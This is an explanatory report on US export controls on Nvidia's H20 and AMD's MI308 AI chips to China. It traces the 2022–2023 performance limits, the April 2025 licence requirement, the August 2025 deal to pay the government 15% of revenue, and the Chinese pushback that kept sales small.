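# From the 2025 H20 revenue-share deal to the January 2026 H200 export approval

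## What was the H20, and why did selling it to China need permission?

The H20 is an artificial intelligence (AI) chip that the US company Nvidia designed mainly for customers in China. Nvidia kept the chip's computing power below a US export limit, and at first could ship it without a licence. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20 and for the MI308, a similar chip from Nvidia's smaller rival AMD. That requirement led first to an arrangement under which the two companies would pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling these chips to China, and then, in January 2026, to a rule that made it possible to export a much stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, to China.

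### Training and inference

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and producing each word of output takes billions of multiplications and additions with those numbers. A general-purpose processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, with fast memory beside them to hold the weights.

Developers use these chips to train AI models and to run them. In training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text or images through the model and adjusts its weights after each batch until the outputs improve. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Training and inference rely most on different parts of the chip, and much of the argument about the H20 depends on this difference.

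In training, the chip fetches a weight from memory once and applies it to a whole batch of examples. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, so their speed largely determines how fast training runs. In inference for a single user, the chip has to read all the weights again for each new token (a word or piece of a word), and it does very little arithmetic with each weight. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read its memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, or all the weights about 57 times a second, which limits it to about 57 tokens a second. Its arithmetic units could in principle handle about 2,100. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users in one pass, but memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second, often limits how fast a trained model can answer. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can therefore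 be poor for training but very good for inference.

### Licences, and the two ways of judging an application

An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled product to a given buyer or country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules for AI chips and issues the licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If a chip fits a technical description on the bureau's list of controlled items, and that entry covers the destination, the seller must apply for a licence before shipping.

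The review policy determines how officials decide on a license application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they judge it on its facts and may still refuse it. A company that expects a refusal may well not bother to apply. For this reason, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, estimated that there would be 100 more applications a year.

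China faced the stricter of two licensing policies for advanced AI chips. The 2023 version of the chip rules set a presumption of denial for Macau and for countries in "Country Group D:5", the bureau's label for places under a US arms embargo, which include China. The same rules set a presumption of approval for the other countries that needed licences.

### The 2022 controls and the chips that Nvidia built around them

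The first broad controls on AI chips came on October 7, 2022, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau explained its aims most fully a year later, when it tightened the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It wanted to hold back China's military modernization and surveillance. It restricted advanced chips because AI models trained on them can help people design and use weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The bureau wrote that China wanted the chips for both the "development and deployment" of such models. Deployment is inference, so the bureau's stated concern covered both training and inference from early on, although the numerical limits restricted training much more.

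The 2022 rule added an entry for high-performance chips, number 3A090, to the control list, effective October 21, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The entry was based on a combination of a chip's computing power and its interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Bandwidth matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links leave fast chips idle.

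Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to investors, describes how the 2022 controls affected its products. The controls covered the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's leading data-centre chips, so the company offered China the A800 and H800 instead. These kept most of the computing power but had slower links, and the control entry covered only chips with both high computing power and fast links. Nvidia could therefore sell them to China without a licence for about a year.

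In October 2023 the bureau closed that route. According to a summary in the National Law Review, it dropped interconnect bandwidth as a test, so a chip with enough computing power now needed a licence however slow its links were. The new rules covered Nvidia's A800 and H800, along with the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. The bureau also extended the controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, because it worried that a Chinese firm could otherwise set up a data centre in a third country and train its models there.

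### Total processing performance

The 2023 rule put the limit in terms of total processing performance (TPP), which, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, replaced an earlier measure of "bits x TOPS" (TOPS being trillions of operations per second). The calculation is short:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Manufacturers count the same way on their data sheets, so anyone can calculate the score by multiplying the published speed by the bit length. The score includes bit length because a chip typically handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the length evens this out, so a manufacturer can't lower the score by quoting speed at a different precision.

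For the H20, the figures in Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* are 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The two calculations agree:

296 × 8 = 2,368

148 × 16 = 2,368

The law firm Wiley describes two licensing tests in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. A chip needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and the H20's is just under half that. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more, such as the H20, also needs a licence if its "performance density", roughly its TPP divided by the area of the silicon, is 5.92 or more. The bureau added this second test so that nobody could get round the first by buying many small chips that add up to one large one.

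The H20 passed the density test because it is a large chip with relatively little computing power. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), it uses the same silicon die as the H100 but has a density of 2.9, compared with the H100's 19.4. Density is computing power divided by die area, so reducing computing power on the same die lowers it. Wccftech's headline figure of 41% fewer cores is consistent with that reduction. TweakTown adds that, by Nvidia's own specifications, the H100 is 6.68 times as fast as the H20, which would put the H100 at more than three times the TPP limit.

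### Why a chip with a seventh of the speed still sold

On those numbers, the H20 was a large step down for training. But neither TPP nor performance density measures memory, and the bureau had just stopped counting interconnect bandwidth, so Nvidia could offer plenty of both. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory running at 4.0 terabytes per second, which Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* describes as an increase over the H100. Its links to other chips run at 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 400 for the A800. The 2023 rule therefore reduced the computing power Nvidia could sell to China but let the company bring back the fast links it had removed a year earlier.

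Within about two weeks of the rule's publication, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that they had thought the rule closed every loophole, but that one of Nvidia's planned chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference with language models. Their headline identifies it as the H20. They were working from specifications, months before volume production, so the 20% should be read as an estimate for a particular kind of workload. The arithmetic above also gives reason to expect the H20 to be faster when reading the weights is the bottleneck, because its memory is faster and most of the H100's extra computing power goes unused.

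"Circumvent" fairly describes the chip's effect on the policy, though Nvidia did nothing unlawful. The bureau had published a limit, and Nvidia designed a chip that fell below it. The problem was that the bureau had limited computing power, which is a reasonable way to slow the training of large models but a weak way to restrict their use once they are trained.

### The licence requirement of April 2025

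On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to any other D:5 country, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries. On April 14, officials added that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". Nvidia disclosed the requirement on April 15 in its *Form 8-K* (2025), the form American companies use to report important events to investors.

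The requirement applied to the H20 and to any other chip that achieved its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two, regardless of computing power. Officials left the 4,800 limit unchanged and based the new requirement on two features the limit didn't cover. The bureau had stopped using one of those features as a test eighteen months before.

According to Nvidia, officials cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. This fits the choice of features, since a supercomputer depends on moving data quickly among many processors. It also fits the older rules, which had restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers since 2022. But Nvidia's secondhand account is a single sentence in a company filing, and it doesn't show how much inference, the H20's strongest use, mattered to officials.

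*Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, by Nellis and Freifeld for Reuters, reported that the Commerce Department had confirmed the requirement also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips. AMD told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that it expected to apply for licences but could not guarantee that it would get them. That caution was reasonable, given how the bureau had treated applications for China since 2023.

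### What it cost the companies

Nvidia first warned of charges of up to about $5.5 billion, and its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading, Fortune (2025) reported. Such a charge is an accounting loss on goods the company already has or has committed to buy, which here meant finished H20s, parts for more of them, and supplier orders it couldn't cancel. Nvidia had few other customers for the H20 because it had designed the chip for China. The charge for the quarter ending April 27 came to $4.5 billion, lower than first warned, because Nvidia was able to reuse some of the materials.

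Nvidia also lost sales. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement arrived and had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion in the same quarter. It forecast total revenue of $45 billion for the following quarter, about $8 billion less than it would have forecast without the restriction. Without the charge, the company's adjusted gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods) would have been 71.3% instead of 61.0%.

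AMD's charge was smaller but had a greater effect because AMD is a smaller company. It had warned of a charge of up to about $800 million, and AMD (2025) recorded roughly that amount in the second quarter of 2025. It ended the quarter with an operating loss of $134 million on record revenue of $7.7 billion. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $670 million.

In the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025, less than three weeks after the requirement arrived, customers with billing addresses in China and Hong Kong accounted for $5.5 billion of Nvidia's $44.1 billion in revenue, or 12.5%, up from 9.6% a year earlier. Billing addresses are an imperfect guide to where chips end up. A fifth of Nvidia's revenue that quarter was billed through Singapore, where customers centralize their invoices, but the goods were almost always shipped elsewhere. Still, H20 sales were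 $4.6 billion, compared with the $5.5 billion billed to China and Hong Kong, which suggests that this one chip made up most of Nvidia's business in China by the spring of 2025.

The ban threatened Nvidia's position in China but not the company as a whole, because its other sales grew enough that total revenue still rose 69% year on year. In its May 2025 quarterly report, Nvidia described its options for supplying Chinese data centres within the rules as "limited" and warned that it might be unable to design another chip that was both competitive there and acceptable to the US government. In that case, it said, it would effectively lose the Chinese data-centre market.

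## How did a ban in April become a 15% deal in August?

The government reversed the H20 ban in two steps. In mid-July 2025 it promised Nvidia licences. Officials attributed that decision to the trade talks with China, competition with Chinese chipmakers and the chip's age. In early August, as the government issued the first licences, President Trump settled on a 15% share of the revenue in return. The payment became public only in August.

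### The assurance of July 14

Nvidia said in a blog post late on Monday, July 14, that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the government had assured it that the licences would be granted. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump in Washington earlier that month. He was in Beijing when the post appeared, and he repeated the news on Chinese state television, as Fortune (2025) reported. AMD said in July that it too could resume sales of the MI308. Neither company had a licence yet, and the government began reviewing the H20 applications only in late July.

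The promise came in the middle of a trade war. That spring the United States had raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China had raised tariffs on American goods to 125%. China also suspended exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and of which it supplies about 90% of the world's total. The United States responded by blocking exports of chip-design software, aircraft parts and other goods, then eased those controls as the two sides negotiated (Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*).

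Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the H20 to these talks the day after Nvidia's post. He told CNBC that "in the magnets deal with the Chinese" the United States had said it would start selling the chips again, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). He said much the same to Reuters, in a report carried by GDN Online. Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025) reports that on July 23 he said the United States had offered to lift the H20 controls if China loosened its restrictions on magnets. This is the best documented of the reasons officials gave, because the responsible cabinet member stated it three times on the record.

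Negotiating over export controls was also a departure from past practice. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator who served under presidents of both parties, said the controls were never negotiable in her time. She expected Beijing to press for further loosening now that Washington had shown it would bargain.

### The other reasons officials gave

Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", as quoted by Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*. The stack is the chips and the software used to program them. Developers who have written and tuned code for Nvidia's software have to redo much of that work to switch to another maker's chips. On this reasoning, H20 sales would slow the spread of chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also spoke of taking market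 share from Huawei, according to Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*. In August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said that the United States didn't want the standard to become Chinese.

The same officials played down the chip. Sacks called it "deprecated", the term programmers use for something still available but superseded. Lutnick said the administration had at first thought the H20 "pretty powerful", but that it had since fallen to fourth among the chips the United States could sell and was comparable to Huawei's best.

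The trade talks explain the timing of the three-month reversal much better than the H20's age does. Nvidia began shipping a newer system, the GB300, between late April and late July, which may have moved the H20 down a place in the ranking. But the H20 could still move data as fast as it had in April, and selling a newer chip elsewhere did not reduce the supercomputer risk that officials had cited that month.

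The reasons are also in some tension. If the H20 was outdated and Huawei already had its equal, China would seem to have little reason to give up anything for it. One possible explanation is that Chinese companies had access to comparable chips but not to enough of them. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that China's private technology companies "really need those chips". Lutnick was less certain than his slogans suggested. In the July 23 interview, he answered "That's nuanced" to his own question about where the line on exports should fall and whether the H20 was below it.

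Members of Congress disputed the facts as well as the policy. On July 18 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei could then make, and recalled his own strong support for the April ban (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He and Lutnick may have disagreed partly because the H20 combines modest arithmetic speed with high memory bandwidth, so a rival chip could match its speed and still fall well short on bandwidth.

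In a July 27 letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), Democratic Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks asked why the administration was lifting the controls after only three months. They also challenged Bessent's justification that Huawei and others "already have an equivalent chip". More than 20 former national security officials and five Senate Democrats asked the Commerce Department to reverse the decision, as Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025) reported. Nvidia called such criticism "misguided" and said it was at odds with the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025).

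### Six days in August

The Financial Times reported that Huang met Trump again on Wednesday, August 6, and that the Commerce Department started issuing H20 licences on Friday, August 8, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia, AMD Agree to 15% Chip Revenue Share With US*. The department approved AMD's exports at the same time, according to the summary in TrendForce's *NVIDIA, AMD Make Historic Deal* (2025).

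The terms became public on Sunday, August 10, when the Financial Times, citing a US official, reported that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD 15% of its revenue from the MI308. Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported the same terms for Bloomberg in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, citing an anonymous source. That source may have been the same official, so the two reports may not be independent.

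Trump confirmed the bargain the next day at a White House news conference about crime in Washington, which began at 10:38 a.m. (Office of the Federal Register, *The President's News Conference*, 2025). When a reporter asked about the chips more than an hour later, Trump said he had asked Huang for 20% "for the country" and Huang had replied, "would you make it 15?" (CNN transcript, *Trump Deploys National Guard to D.C*, 2025). He called the H20 obsolete and said Huawei had a chip that did the same thing. He described the export restriction as a restrictive covenant, a property-law term for a limit on what an owner may do with land, and said he wanted payment for giving Nvidia "a release" from it.

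The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that the government's share would have been about $1.1 billion on the $7.1 billion of H20s that Nvidia could have sold in the quarter ending in late April without the ban.

Trump's account does not fit well with the July announcement. He told the story as if Huang had asked for permission and he had named a price, but Nvidia had reported more than three weeks earlier that the government had promised the licences. He also did not mention magnets in that answer. Lutnick described the release of the H20 as an exchange with China, whereas Trump described it as an exchange with Nvidia.

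Wang reconciled the two by arguing that the trade truce had already produced the decision to allow sales, and that the 15% was an add-on, an "opportunity to raise government revenue". The dates support his view, since the promise came in July and the negotiation over money in August. Officials may still have held back the licences until Nvidia agreed to pay. Trump's remark that he wanted payment "if I'm going to do that" and the two-day gap between the meeting and the first licences both suggest this, but neither proves it. The department had begun its review only in late July, so some of the delay may have been ordinary processing.

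### What officials confirmed

Trump's statement was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. The reporter had asked about both Nvidia and AMD, but Trump described negotiating only with Huang, and OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025) also reported only a deal with Nvidia. The Associated Press story that Fortune ran as *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) said he had confirmed terms for both companies. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, AMD Reach Deal to Give US a Cut* (2025) was more careful, attributing the Nvidia terms to Trump and AMD's to an unnamed person. White House officials then confirmed that the deal covered AMD, and on August 12 the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said on camera that it "stands with these two companies".

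Trump also didn't say whether the 15% was of revenue or profit. The reporter's question referred to "15 percent of the profits", and he gave only the numbers. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $50 to make and sell, 15% of revenue is $15 and 15% of profit is $7.50. Revenue is almost certainly right, because the unnamed official had said revenue and Nvidia later used the same word when it told investors what officials expected. Even so, some later reports and officials' descriptions switched between the two.

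Bessent credited Trump with the idea, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Is Open to Discussing Use of Nvidia Chips With China* (2025), and Leavitt also credited the president, along with "his brain trust on his trade team".

The companies confirmed much less, so in the first days the public had only the government's description of the deal. Asked about it, Nvidia said it followed the government's rules for taking part in world markets, hadn't shipped an H20 to China for months, and hoped the rules would let American companies compete there. AMD did not respond to several outlets that asked.

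### No written terms

Some career staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, including lawyers, learned of the arrangement from the news, a bureau official told Export Compliance Daily (*US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, 2025). An official at the bureau also said that the licences did not list the payment as a condition.

The government normally sets the terms of a controlled sale in the licence, and the bureau can penalize an exporter under export law for breaking them. A published regulation would have specified for every exporter which sales the payment applied to, how to calculate it, when to pay and to whom. The 15% was in neither the licences nor a regulation, so it was unclear what the government could do if a company didn't pay, other than refuse its next licence.

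Jeannette Chu, a former senior adviser at the bureau who had moved to the National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, asked whether the payment was part of the process that began in April. The bureau had imposed the April requirement through "is informed" letters, which tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular product. She also asked how the usual review by several government departments would apply to these exports.

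White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt told reporters on August 12 that the Commerce Department was still working out the deal's legality and mechanics, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trump’s Export Deals With Nvidia, AMD Could Expand to Other Firms* (2025). The department had started issuing licences four days earlier. The department and the bureau did not respond to the publication's repeated requests for comment.

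The following day, Bessent said the money would pay down the national debt and hinted that some might reach taxpayers if the programme did well, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Bessent says unusual Nvidia, AMD revenue-sharing deal could be a ‘model’*. His remarks left open how the government would collect the money.

Nvidia gave the clearest account of the missing paperwork on August 27, in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but that the government had not published a regulation codifying it. She said some customers in China had received licences in the preceding weeks, but Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them. Without revenue from those sales, no payment could have been due.

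The company put the same points in its quarterly filing, which Capital Brief quotes. According to Fortune (2025), it added that any request for a share of the revenue could expose it to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that had no such arrangement. Trump had described a "little deal", but Nvidia wrote of an expectation and a possible request, and did not tell its investors that it had agreed to pay. It had reasons to be cautious, since calling the payment a firm obligation could have weakened its position in a later dispute. But misleading investors about what it owed would also have been a legal risk, so the filing is good evidence that no regulation required the payment more than two weeks after the president announced it.

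### Other deals of the same summer

The 15% deal was one of several in which the administration sought something directly from a company. On August 11, the day Trump confirmed the deal, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was due at the White House, days after Trump had called for his dismissal over his ties to Chinese businesses. By August 22 Trump was saying that Intel had agreed to give the government 10% of the company, according to Fortune. Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal* reports that the administration converted about $11 billion in subsidies and grants into a stake of nearly 10%. The administration had also intervened earlier in U.S. Steel. The government gave Intel financial support in exchange for shares, whose value depends on the whole company. It offered Nvidia and AMD permission to make particular sales to one country and sought a cut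 of those sales in return. Only the Nvidia and AMD deal therefore gave the government a financial interest in approving exports that it had restricted on security grounds.

### The first reactions

Former officials focused on that interest. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing in the Biden administration, said she was "speechless" and called the arrangement a quid pro quo that had no place in national security. Peter Harrell, who served on the National Security Council under Biden, warned that agencies would have a reason to issue harmful licences "because they want the cash". Several former officials and industry lawyers wondered whether the government might make similar deals on sales to companies on the Entity List, which lists foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions.

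Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, argued that the government should prohibit sales that endanger security, and that a payment does not reduce the danger. Moolenaar objected to the precedent because it would encourage the government to grant licences for technology that improves China's AI. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, compared accepting security risks for tax revenue to cutting the defence budget. Several of these critics also doubted that the government could lawfully collect the money.

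Bessent answered them on Bloomberg TV on August 13. Asked whether the deal put a price on national security, he said there were "no national security concerns here", because the H20 was "four, five, six levels down the chip stack". Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be 'Beta Test' for Future Export Deals* (2025) reports that he also presented the arrangement as a model for other industries. When the interviewer raised a Wall Street Journal editorial that called the deal a step towards government control of business, he dismissed the paper's writers as "grumpy old men".

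If Bessent was right that the chip was harmless, then charging a fee to export it didn't sell any security, which answers Krishnamoorthi's objection. But then it would be hard to justify requiring a licence for the H20 at all, and without that requirement Trump would have had no "release" to offer Nvidia. The administration could have lifted the April requirement and let both companies sell freely. Instead, it kept the requirement and asked for a share of the sales, which is easier to explain as a way to raise money or keep leverage over China than as a judgement about the chip's risks.

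Six senior Senate Democrats wrote to Trump on August 15 and called the fee "in effect, a commission on a sale". They demanded details by August 22 (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China Raises Legal*, 2025). According to The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Trump to walk back Nvidia, AMD deal*, they asked who had taken part in the negotiations, what legal standards applied, how the government would determine and collect the 15%, and how it would spend the money. Nvidia responded that banning the H20 had cost American taxpayers billions of dollars "without any benefit".

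Fifteen House Democrats asked on September 11 for an immediate briefing on the details of the deal Trump had negotiated, in a letter published by Rep. Linda Sánchez's office (2025). A month after the deal was announced, they were still relying on press quotations of Trump and his officials for its terms.

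## Why did the 15% deal bring in so little money?

Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the licences it received in August 2025, largely because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying them. The US government's 15% share of those sales would be about $9 million. AMD sold about $390 million of its MI308 chips to China in the last quarter of 2025. There is no public record of either company paying the US government its share.

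A US licence let Nvidia ship to a particular customer, but the customer still had to want the chip and get it into China. Chinese officials publicly questioned the H20 on July 31, eight days before the Commerce Department began issuing licences and ten days before the 15% deal became public, so their resistance can't have started as a reaction to the payment.

### The summons of July 31

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, first summoned Nvidia and announced the summons on its website. The state news agency Xinhua repeated the announcement the same day in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator wanted Nvidia to explain the risk of "back doors", or hidden ways to get round a product's normal security, in the H20. According to Fortune (2025), the concern was that someone could track the chips and turn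 them off remotely.

The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, which translates the notice, adds that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty. Nvidia could still sell the chip, but a Chinese company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on H20s had a good reason to wait, since the regulator might later decide the chips were unsafe.

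The notice, quoted by TRT World, gave two grounds: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in advanced chips sold abroad, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "mature". The first is about what Congress might require in future. The second is closer to an accusation, but Nvidia could have these technologies without having built them into the H20. The regulator did not name the experts or describe any test of an H20.

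Nvidia denied the Chinese allegation about the H20 the same evening, saying that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control. Nvidia's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* added that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and criticized American proposals to require such switches. In its *2026 Annual Report*, Nvidia told investors that mandatory tracking or throttling could introduce vulnerabilities and reduce demand.

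Chinese commentators also left open whether the chips had back doors. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, defended the summons as normal international practice but spoke of what would follow "if" they did, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

### Guidance not to buy, and a pause in production

Most of the evidence for what happened next comes from unnamed sources. On August 12, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. Its sources said the guidance was strongest for government and national security work. In some of the notices, the authorities asked companies why they needed the H20 when they could buy Chinese chips. The notices were not published, so it is hard to know how many companies received them or how firmly officials meant them.

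About ten days later, The Information reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on the H20, and Reuters published a similar report based on its own sources. Nvidia did not confirm a halt, but said it constantly managed its supply chain in response to market conditions.

If Nvidia did pause production, the pause was a result of weak demand, not the cause of the low sales. On August 27, its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter ending in October if "geopolitical issues" eased, and could supply more if it got more orders. Nvidia left those sales out of its official forecast. It evidently had the chips or could get them, but did not want investors to count on customers buying them.

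### The pressure spreads to other Nvidia products

On September 15, China's antitrust regulator published a preliminary finding against Nvidia over the conditions China had set when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. According to Nvidia, the regulator found that the company had broken those conditions by unfairly offering Chinese customers degraded products. Nvidia had degraded the products to comply with US export controls.

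This second official act meant that Nvidia risked a penalty in China for selling weaker chips there, while American law barred it from selling full-strength ones without a licence. The finding was a formal complaint about chips like the H20, though it did not forbid anyone to buy one.

Two days later, the Financial Times reported that the cyberspace regulator had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. In October, it reported that customs officers were checking chip shipments at major Chinese ports, at first to make sure companies had stopped ordering Nvidia's China-specific chips. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in response to the September report that he was disappointed.

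Nvidia later supported the general picture in its annual report, writing that the Chinese government had discouraged customers from "purchasing, importing, or using" its data-centre products, including any designed for China to comply with US controls. This matches the reported guidance and customs checks quite well, and a company can face legal action for misleading investors in such a document. But Nvidia gave no dates and named no agencies, so the details of each step still depend on the newspapers' sources.

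| Step | Date in 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace regulator summons Nvidia over the H20 | July 31 | Official notice |
| Authorities advise companies against the H20 | Reported August 12 | Unnamed sources; Nvidia later confirmed the discouragement in general terms |
| Nvidia tells suppliers to pause H20 work | Reported in late August | Unnamed sources |
| Antitrust regulator issues preliminary finding | September 15 | Official finding |
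| Regulator tells companies to drop the RTX Pro 6000D | Reported September 17 | Unnamed sources; covered by Nvidia's general statement |
| Customs officers step up checks on chips | Reported in October | Unnamed sources; covered by Nvidia's general statement |

### Why Chinese officials turned the chip away

The official reason was security, and the concern had some basis. Members of Congress were proposing to put tracking into exported chips, and a government that depends on a rival's hardware has reason to worry about what that hardware can do. The reported emphasis on government and national security work fits this explanation. But Nvidia had sold billions of dollars' worth of H20s before the April ban, and the regulator made no public demand about back doors until the chip was about to return. A flaw in the H20 also wouldn't by itself explain an antitrust case about selling weaker products.

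Another explanation is that American officials offended Chinese leaders. The Financial Times reported in August, again citing unnamed sources, that senior Chinese leaders found Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remarks insulting. The summons came about two weeks after he talked about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, so the timing fits. However, the remark also described a strategy. Lutnick had more or less said that buying H20s would delay China's own chip industry, and a Chinese official could have drawn that conclusion without taking offence.

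Of the possible motives, support for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers has the best evidence. Nvidia said in its annual report that the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from the company's Chinese competitors. Chinese chipmakers need large orders to pay for better designs, and they need developers to write and tune software for their chips. Big H20 purchases would have taken some of those orders and developers away. This motive also explains why officials extended the pressure to another Nvidia chip in September, even though the back-door allegation had been about the H20.

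A Chinese plan for data centres is weaker evidence of the same thing. Nvidia told investors that a government agency had endorsed standards for how much computing a chip does per watt of power and per unit of memory bandwidth. Each second, the H20 does 296 trillion operations and reads 4.0 trillion bytes, or 74 operations per byte. The H100 has more than six times the computing power and slower memory, so its ratio is more than six times as high. A minimum ratio could easily exclude the H20. Nvidia warned that officials could apply the plan in a way that kept its products out, though they might simply want efficient data centres.

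The industrial explanation has a weakness, because Chinese technology companies still needed the H20, as the researcher Ray Wang had said, and turning it away would have left them with less computing power in the short run. The government may have considered that loss acceptable. It may also have expected companies to manage with the H20s they already had, Chinese chips, and computing rented abroad.

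Finally, Beijing may have been bargaining. Treating the H20 as unwanted let China argue that it had received very little in the magnets deal. China could also have been holding out for a better chip, and Nvidia was openly asking Washington to approve its newer Blackwell chips for sale there. But if that was the main aim, Chinese officials should have welcomed the much stronger H200 when it became available, and in early 2026 Nvidia still didn't know whether they would allow it into the country.

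These motives are compatible, and no public document ranks them. The wish to build up domestic chipmakers was a major one, since it accounts for the length and breadth of the campaign. The security allegations and Lutnick's remarks better explain why the campaign began in late July. Nvidia gave investors a vaguer explanation. Kress said in November that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and an increasingly competitive Chinese market. Claims of growing Chinese competition helped Nvidia lobby for permission to sell stronger chips, but the company had no obvious reason to invent the political obstacle.

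### What Nvidia and AMD sold

Nvidia's H20 sales were $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in late April 2025. In the next quarter, which ended in late July, the April licence requirement was in force and Nvidia sold no H20s in China. It sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China that quarter, but that sale needed no licence, and the 15% did not apply (Nvidia, 2025).

The quarter ending on October 26 was the first full test of the August licences. Kress said in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that H20 sales were about $50 million. That was 1% to 2.5% of the $2 billion to $5 billion she had said was possible. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57.0 billion, and in its written results the company called the H20's contribution "insignificant".

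By the time of its annual report in early 2026, Nvidia had made about $60 million in revenue from H20s sold under the August licences. If all its H20 sales in the October quarter were licensed, only about $10 million of that came later. Before the April requirement, Nvidia had been on course to sell $7.1 billion of H20s in a single quarter, or about $78 million a day, which is more than it had made under the licences in total.

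AMD's sales came later and were larger. AMD reported no MI308 revenue from China in the third quarter of 2025, then about $390 million in the fourth. It also reversed about $360 million of the charges it had taken on MI308 inventory, which reduced the net charge for the year from around $800 million to $440 million.

AMD sold over six times as much as Nvidia while Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of American AI chips, partly because its customers had chosen their chips before Beijing's campaign began. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in February 2026 that the orders dated "from very early in 2025", before the licence requirement, and that AMD filled them under a licence it already had (Gairola, 2026). The sales show that the Chinese government did not stop every such import, and they are consistent with the fact that its public complaints were about Nvidia.

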